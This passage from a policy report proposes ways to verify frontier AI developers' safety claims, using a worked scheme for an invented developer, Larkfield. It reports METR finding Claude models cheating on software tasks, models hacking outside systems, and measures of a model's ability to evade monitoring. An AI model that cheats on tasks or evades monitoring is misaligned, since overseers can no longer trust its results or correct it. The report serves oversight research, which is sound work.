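ARI would put government examiners in charge instead. Its plan covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Examiners would check whether each developer follows its safety framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. Private firms could eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government would decide whether the frameworks meet the standards.

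Private firms would take on assessments one area of risk at a time. At first, a government team and a private firm chosen by the developer would both examine the company. Later, two private firms could do most of the examining, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. Developers would pay through a fund run by the regulator, and a large difference between the two assessments would trigger a review. These rules address the conflict of interest that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat, although the developer would still choose one of its examiners.

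Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that private auditing avoids giving one institution too much power. ARI replies that no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet, and expects the government to lack capacity rather than competence. Neither side has much direct evidence, because nobody has run either system for frontier AI.

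The secrecy of the current American framework is a reason for caution about ARI's approach. Under ARI's plan, the federal standards would be public, and an emergency order to stop work would lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court, which would make arbitrary decisions harder. Developers would have to publish their frameworks and risk reports, but the plan does not require the government to publish what its examiners find at each company.

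### Measurements that do not use company reports

Outsiders can also measure a model's behaviour without relying on the developer's report. When METR measured the length of software tasks that Claude models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than double Opus 4.5's rate.

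Anthropic had claimed to have some evidence that its efforts to give Opus 4.6 a good character had largely worked. METR mostly accepted this, but thought the cheating and other misbehaviour were in tension with it.

METR cautioned that the comparisons were rough. In the first comparison, it had run the two models on different infrastructure and had not checked them for cheating in the same way. Tests of released models also cannot cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

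### Trade secrets, security and the shortage of assessors

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because an assessor who works for several companies could carry one company's training methods to another, even by accident. Companies planning a merger face a similar problem and often use "clean teams", whose members study confidential records but stay out of decisions in which the information would give an advantage. AI assessors could work under similar rules, using monitored computers at the developer's offices.

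These precautions protect secrets from competitors, but they do not help the public judge evidence that a developer has redacted. METR's terms in November at least allowed it to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. A second assessor with the same access could then check METR's reasoning without publishing secrets.

Security is a stronger objection where assessors need access to model weights, because each added person or connection gives a thief another possible way in. Many checks, such as confirming when a test took place, do not require that access. For more in-depth assessments, researchers have tried secure computing environments that protect both the developer's model and the assessor's tests. Anthropic and the UK institute have taken part in such trials, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

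Assessors are in short supply. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessments. METR had between 21 and 50 employees.

The shortage may still be manageable if assessors concentrate on a few companies. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks and covered one main question. At that rate, studying four areas of risk at each of six companies would take about 660 person-weeks, or a year's work for around 14 people. The real number would probably be higher, because level 2 audits go deeper and experts in biological weapons cannot simply switch to computer security.

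Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to audit and letting lead auditors hire specialists from other firms. They also warn that demand could grow faster than the supply of competent auditors, which would encourage firms to sell quick, superficial audits. A government could reduce that danger by at first requiring deep audits of only the most advanced developers, then adding others as more people learn to do the work.

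## A reporting scheme built from these cases

A voluntary reporting scheme for frontier AI developers could combine parts that worked in mining, pollution control and telecommunications, though nobody has tried the whole combination. A year at Larkfield, an invented developer, shows how the parts would fit together. Larkfield's figures and the scheme's exact numbers are illustrative.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia already have a forum where they could negotiate such a scheme. In September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and their representatives will meet regularly to agree on standards, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact that President Trump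 called "morally binding". The accord calls for each company to set up internal safety controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But each company appoints its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat.

Larkfield's scheme has a 12-seat Board. Developers hold four seats, civil society groups and academics hold four, and organisations that use the reports, such as insurers and large customers, hold the other four. In the Global Network Initiative, by contrast, companies have half the votes on assessments, which makes it easier for them to protect each other.

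Any company that trains general-purpose models can join, and is expected to once its models score close to the best on shared tests, however much computing power it used. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 uses the same number as its threshold, so a scheme that applied it to each model separately would miss some of the most capable systems.

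| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Larkfield files its annual report |
| 30 April | Corrections close, and the scheme draws ten claims by public lottery |
| May to July | Assessors check the claims |
| August | Larkfield has four weeks to respond |
| September | The scheme publishes the findings |
| October | Any suspension takes effect |
| Every 90 days | Larkfield reports on the models it uses internally |

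### What Larkfield reports

The Board writes the questions, and Larkfield must answer each one or write "withheld" and give a reason. This makes omissions harder to overlook, which matters because readers in a laboratory experiment were too trusting when information was missing.

Every factual statement in the report is a numbered claim with a date, a quantity and a model version. Larkfield's claim 17, for example, is that six people from an outside laboratory tested version 4.1 from 1 to 12 February 2027, before its release, and got it to help with a biological weapon in 3 of 60 attempts. Larkfield may also write that its testing was "rigorous", as OpenAI did in its Hiroshima answers, but such statements appear in a separate list of opinions.

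Larkfield publishes a redline of each change to its safety framework before the change takes effect, because Zhu found prose summaries unreliable. The scheme saves every version and every linked page, since Anthropic answered one Hiroshima question with a link to a page it could later edit. If a commitment is ambiguous, the Board adopts the interpretation less favorable to Larkfield. Otherwise, a company could benefit from its own unclear wording, as critics accused OpenAI of doing in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

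### Models used inside the company

Larkfield also has to report on its internal models. Charnock and colleagues would include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, even if the public can use it too. If Larkfield's public chatbot also writes the company's training code, Larkfield has to report that use.

Charnock and colleagues list many possible disclosures but give priority to four questions:

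- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor its models for, and how will it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

They recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of these models changes significantly. A change is significant if, for example, it invalidates the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe. If nothing important has changed, Larkfield can mostly reaffirm its last report. System cards come out only with new models, so a company that relied on them could leave months of internal research unreported.

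The public gets a summary and the assessors get the details, a split that Ding's model of a technology race supports.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. That seems too optimistic, because someone has to discover that the claim is false first. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to do so without access to the developer's systems.

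Suppose Larkfield reports that human experts reviewed 85% of the changes to its training pipeline. Only Larkfield's own logs can confirm this, but the scheme can make them harder to rewrite unnoticed. Each week, Larkfield submits a digital fingerprint of the log files to the scheme. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the files' contents but stops matching if anyone edits them. An assessor can then tell whether the logs have changed since that week, but not whether staff recorded the truth.

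### Outside evidence for each kind of claim

| Larkfield's claim | Outside evidence | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| An outside laboratory tested the model before release | The laboratory's dated logs | Whether better testers would have found more |
| The company used 10 million chip-hours | The cloud provider's usage and billing records | What each job was for |
| Three incidents affected other organisations | Reports from customers and victims | Incidents that no outsider noticed |
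| No manager overruled a safety objection | Interviews with protected staff | What happened in meetings that few people attended |
| The model gave dangerous help in 3 of 60 attempts | A repeat of the test on the stored model | How the model behaves when it does not recognise a test |
| Experts reviewed 85% of training changes | None | |
| No serious incident occurred inside the company | None, unless an employee comes forward | |
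| The risk of catastrophe is very low | None | |

Auditors could check computing records much as the EITI reconciles company and government accounts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The companies would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research that advances capabilities and 19% for serving customers.

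Suppose Larkfield's log accounts for 9.1 million chip-hours, but its cloud provider billed it for 10 million. Larkfield shows that 300,000 of the missing hours were idle time, and the scheme publishes the other 600,000 as an unexplained difference. The assessors then know to ask about those hours, which could reflect a bookkeeping error or an undisclosed training run.

The provider's bill cannot show whether Larkfield labelled its jobs honestly. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that the line between capabilities research and other research is hard to define, so assessors would need to examine a sample of jobs. If Larkfield owned its data centre, it would have no such bill, and electricity records would give only a rough upper limit on how much computing it did.

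At least one developer is willing to publish figures like these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor the figures.

The scheme gives customers and other organisations an address for reporting problems, and compares their reports with Larkfield's list of incidents. Victims can notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

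Staff may know about a danger long before outsiders do. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Larkfield's assessors therefore interview safety staff of their own choosing. SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover reports to private assessors, so Larkfield has to promise, in a written contract that employees can enforce, not to punish anyone for talking to an assessor.

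### Checking ten claims out of forty

Larkfield's annual report contains 52 claims, and 40 of them have some outside evidence. Checking all 40 thoroughly would be expensive, so the scheme picks ten by lottery after Larkfield files the report. In the Global Network Initiative, the company and its assessor choose the cases together.

Suppose four of the 40 claims are false. The first claim drawn has a 36/40 chance of being true. If it is, the next has a 35/39 chance, and so on to 27/31 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a chance of about 0.30 that all ten are true, so the lottery has about a 70% chance of picking at least one false claim.

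| False claims among the 40 | Claims checked | Chance of picking at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25% |
| 4 | 10 | 70% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 4 | 20 | 95% |

A company that tells one important lie is much less likely to be caught than one that tells four. The assessors therefore also pick out and check a few claims that would be especially dangerous if false.

The 70% figure also assumes that an assessor who checks a false claim always recognises it. If assessors recognised only half of the false claims they checked, the chance of catching Larkfield would fall to about 42%. It would be close to zero if Larkfield put all its lies among the 12 claims without outside evidence. The scheme lists those claims under a separate heading, so that buyers and insurers know to give them less weight.

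Larkfield can publicly correct any claim without penalty until the day of the draw. This gives honest staff time to fix mistakes and a nervous manager a reason to admit that a claim was false.

### Who pays the assessors

Larkfield pays a fee based on its revenue into a common pool that pays the assessors. The scheme assigns assessors at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. Gujarat's auditors became far more accurate under a similar arrangement.

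Because qualified AI assessors are scarce, each one stays with Larkfield for three years. Larkfield has no say in whether an assessor gets another assignment. A second organisation repeats a fifth of the checks without warning, the same share as in Gujarat. Assessors earn a bonus for accuracy on dates, counts and repeatable tests, but not on questions of judgement.

If six developers joined and each assessment cost $1.5 million, the pool would need $9 million a year, excluding the repeat checks. The cost per assessment is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of $1 million or more for an audit based on direct evidence.

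Larkfield may remove trade secrets and security details from the published findings, but the assessor lists what kind of evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it. METR included a table of this kind in its November assessment of Anthropic.

### Suspension unless a majority blocks it

In Larkfield's case, the lottery picks claim 17. The laboratory's log shows that testing lasted three days and began after the model's release. A second assessor examines the log and agrees that the claim was false. Larkfield responds that its staff confused two projects, but cannot produce any record of the second.

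The scheme publishes the finding, and Larkfield's suspension takes effect 30 days later unless at least seven of the Board's 12 members vote to block it. Larkfield cannot vote, and empty seats and abstentions do not count towards the seven. Members who vote to block must publish their reasons. Under this rule, the EITI Board's deadlock over the Philippines would have ended in suspension.

The other developers have at most four votes, so they cannot spare Larkfield the penalty on their own. But errors do more harm when penalties are automatic, so the rule applies only to a false factual claim that matters to safety and that two assessors have confirmed. Larkfield can also appeal to an outside arbitrator, which EITI members cannot do.

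Late reports lead to automatic suspension, as in the EITI. For smaller errors, the scheme gives Larkfield a deadline for correcting them and suspends the company if it misses that deadline. If Larkfield still hasn't fixed the problem after a year of suspension, the scheme removes the company.

### When honesty pays

A company that calculates coldly will be honest if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying.

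Suppose Larkfield gains $7 million by filing four false claims, perhaps because it can release a model earlier. With a 70% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter this. If Larkfield could make the same gain with one false claim, the chance of detection would be only 25%, and the penalty would have to exceed $28 million.

But Larkfield can also quit the scheme. If leaving would cost it $4 million, it will leave rather than pay a $10 million penalty. Its expected loss from lying is then 70% of $4 million, or $2.8 million, which is less than the $7 million it gains. Raising the official penalty to $100 million would not change that loss, because Larkfield would still leave. Even if checks always caught the lie, Larkfield would lose only $4 million. Leaving has to cost more than $10 million for a 70% chance of detection to deter this lie.

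The exit cost includes the embarrassment of leaving after a published finding, so the scheme keeps its findings online after a member leaves. The real figures could be much larger than Larkfield's. If delaying a model would cost a developer $200 million, the exit cost would need to be about $286 million. With the same chance of detection, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter only lies worth less than $700,000, but a company cannot avoid that penalty by leaving a voluntary scheme.

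The calculation treats a company as one person with one set of accounts, but the manager who approves a false claim may get a bonus for an early release and change jobs before the scheme detects it. Larkfield therefore has a named executive sign each report, which at least makes clear who is responsible.

### Making it costly to leave

Larkfield pays a deposit when it joins, as Kolt and colleagues proposed, and loses it if it leaves during an investigation. A deposit is simple, but a large one would discourage companies from joining, so the scheme relies mainly on benefits that a member would lose by leaving. These benefits begin only after a company's first successful assessment, because countries seem to have gained much of the EITI's economic benefit soon after joining.

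Government contracts are the most promising benefit. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality", according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A government can evidently attach conditions to AI purchases without a new law. The order does not show that such conditions change what developers do, and its political content is a warning that officials could use them to reward answers they like. Larkfield's scheme would prevent this by having agencies require only that a supplier be in good standing.

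If Larkfield earned $60 million a year from customers with this requirement, and a fifth of that was profit, leaving would cost it $12 million in the first year. That would be just enough to deter the $7 million lie.

Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that was not in good standing, or charge it more. They have long taken an interest in technical risk, as the American fire insurers' testing bureau shows. According to Deutscher, the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American companies. That suggests some demand for a common standard, but it doesn't show that insurance has made a frontier developer safer. An insurer also has little reason to worry about losses above its policy limit, so it may ignore the largest disasters.

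The evidence on investors is mixed. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The company evidently expected investors to buy shares despite the warning. OpenAI said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". In mining, investment tended to rise after countries joined the EITI, but Azerbaijan left while lenders were considering billions of euros in loans.

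A public listing could still help with verification. American securities law makes companies liable for materially misleading statements in a prospectus. If Larkfield told investors that it was in good standing, it would have a legal reason to make sure the claim was true and to announce a suspension.

### How a shared metric can mislead

Buyers and investors would find one number easier to use than 52 claims. OpenAI recently proposed a number that developers could share, perplexity, though for a different purpose. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree to limit how capable their models become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements and argued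 for using perplexity to compare developers.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large collection of text. If the model gives probability p to each piece of text that comes next, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

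Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's loss figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's models illustrate this. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests, as Faisal reported.

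| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic calculated the scores, and it has a commercial interest in which limits its rivals accept. But Pachocki had also listed progress outside pretraining as a problem with the measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

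Companies could also manipulate a model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, making it look incapable by this measure. An auditor would notice this trick, but detecting subtler versions might require reading the training code and data, or retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. Pachocki's post does not name anyone to do this.

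A limit on pretraining could also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

The figures still have some use despite these problems. Larsen and colleagues favour a limit on perplexity as one part of a larger set of rules, and think an outsider could fairly easily build a shared text collection for measuring it. At present each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The exchange also shows that one company's disclosure can prompt another's, since Anthropic published its figures 12 days after OpenAI.

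Larkfield reports its loss on a text collection that the assessors hold, along with three measures that Kaplan recommends: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up the company's research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also argues for tracking AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring. These measures have weaknesses too, as the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey about AI research showed. The scheme therefore suspends a company only for reporting a score falsely, never for a high or low score.

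### Antitrust, captured seats and absent companies

Antitrust law could restrict the penalties competitors impose on each other, as it did under Responsible Care. Larkfield's scheme reduces this risk by letting assessors' findings trigger suspensions, so no rival has to vote for one. Any developer can join on the same terms, members never see each other's confidential files, and each customer decides for itself whether to require membership. An agreement to report accurately is also easier to defend than an agreement not to train models beyond a shared limit, which restricts what competitors produce. The founders could ask the US Justice Department to review the plan in advance, although a favourable answer would not prevent a private lawsuit.

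Companies or governments might also fill the civil society seats with friendly groups. Guyana's selection of EITI representatives led to a boycott by two prominent organisations. In Larkfield's scheme, civil society groups elect their own representatives, who may not take money from any developer and must disclose personal ties. The pool pays their expenses, so small groups can afford to take part. Representatives can publish a dissent, unlike members of the Global Network Initiative's review groups.

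The voting rule gives companies a reason to keep independent critics on the Board. Blocking a suspension always takes seven votes, so if all four civil society and academic members resigned, a company facing suspension would need seven of the remaining eight. These rules would not stop a developer from winning over representatives with flattery or the prospect of a job. Barring representatives from working for a member company for two years after they leave the Board would help with the job offers.

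Developers with the most to hide may never join. The scheme can still test their released models and score their public disclosures, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index did for companies that submitted nothing. But a bad score may not change their behavior, as xAI and Midjourney showed. Customer requirements would put more pressure on a company that sells to governments or large businesses, but very little on one that sells mainly to individuals.

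No voluntary scheme can inspect the internal models of a company that refuses to take part. A government needs legal powers like those of the European Commission to do that.
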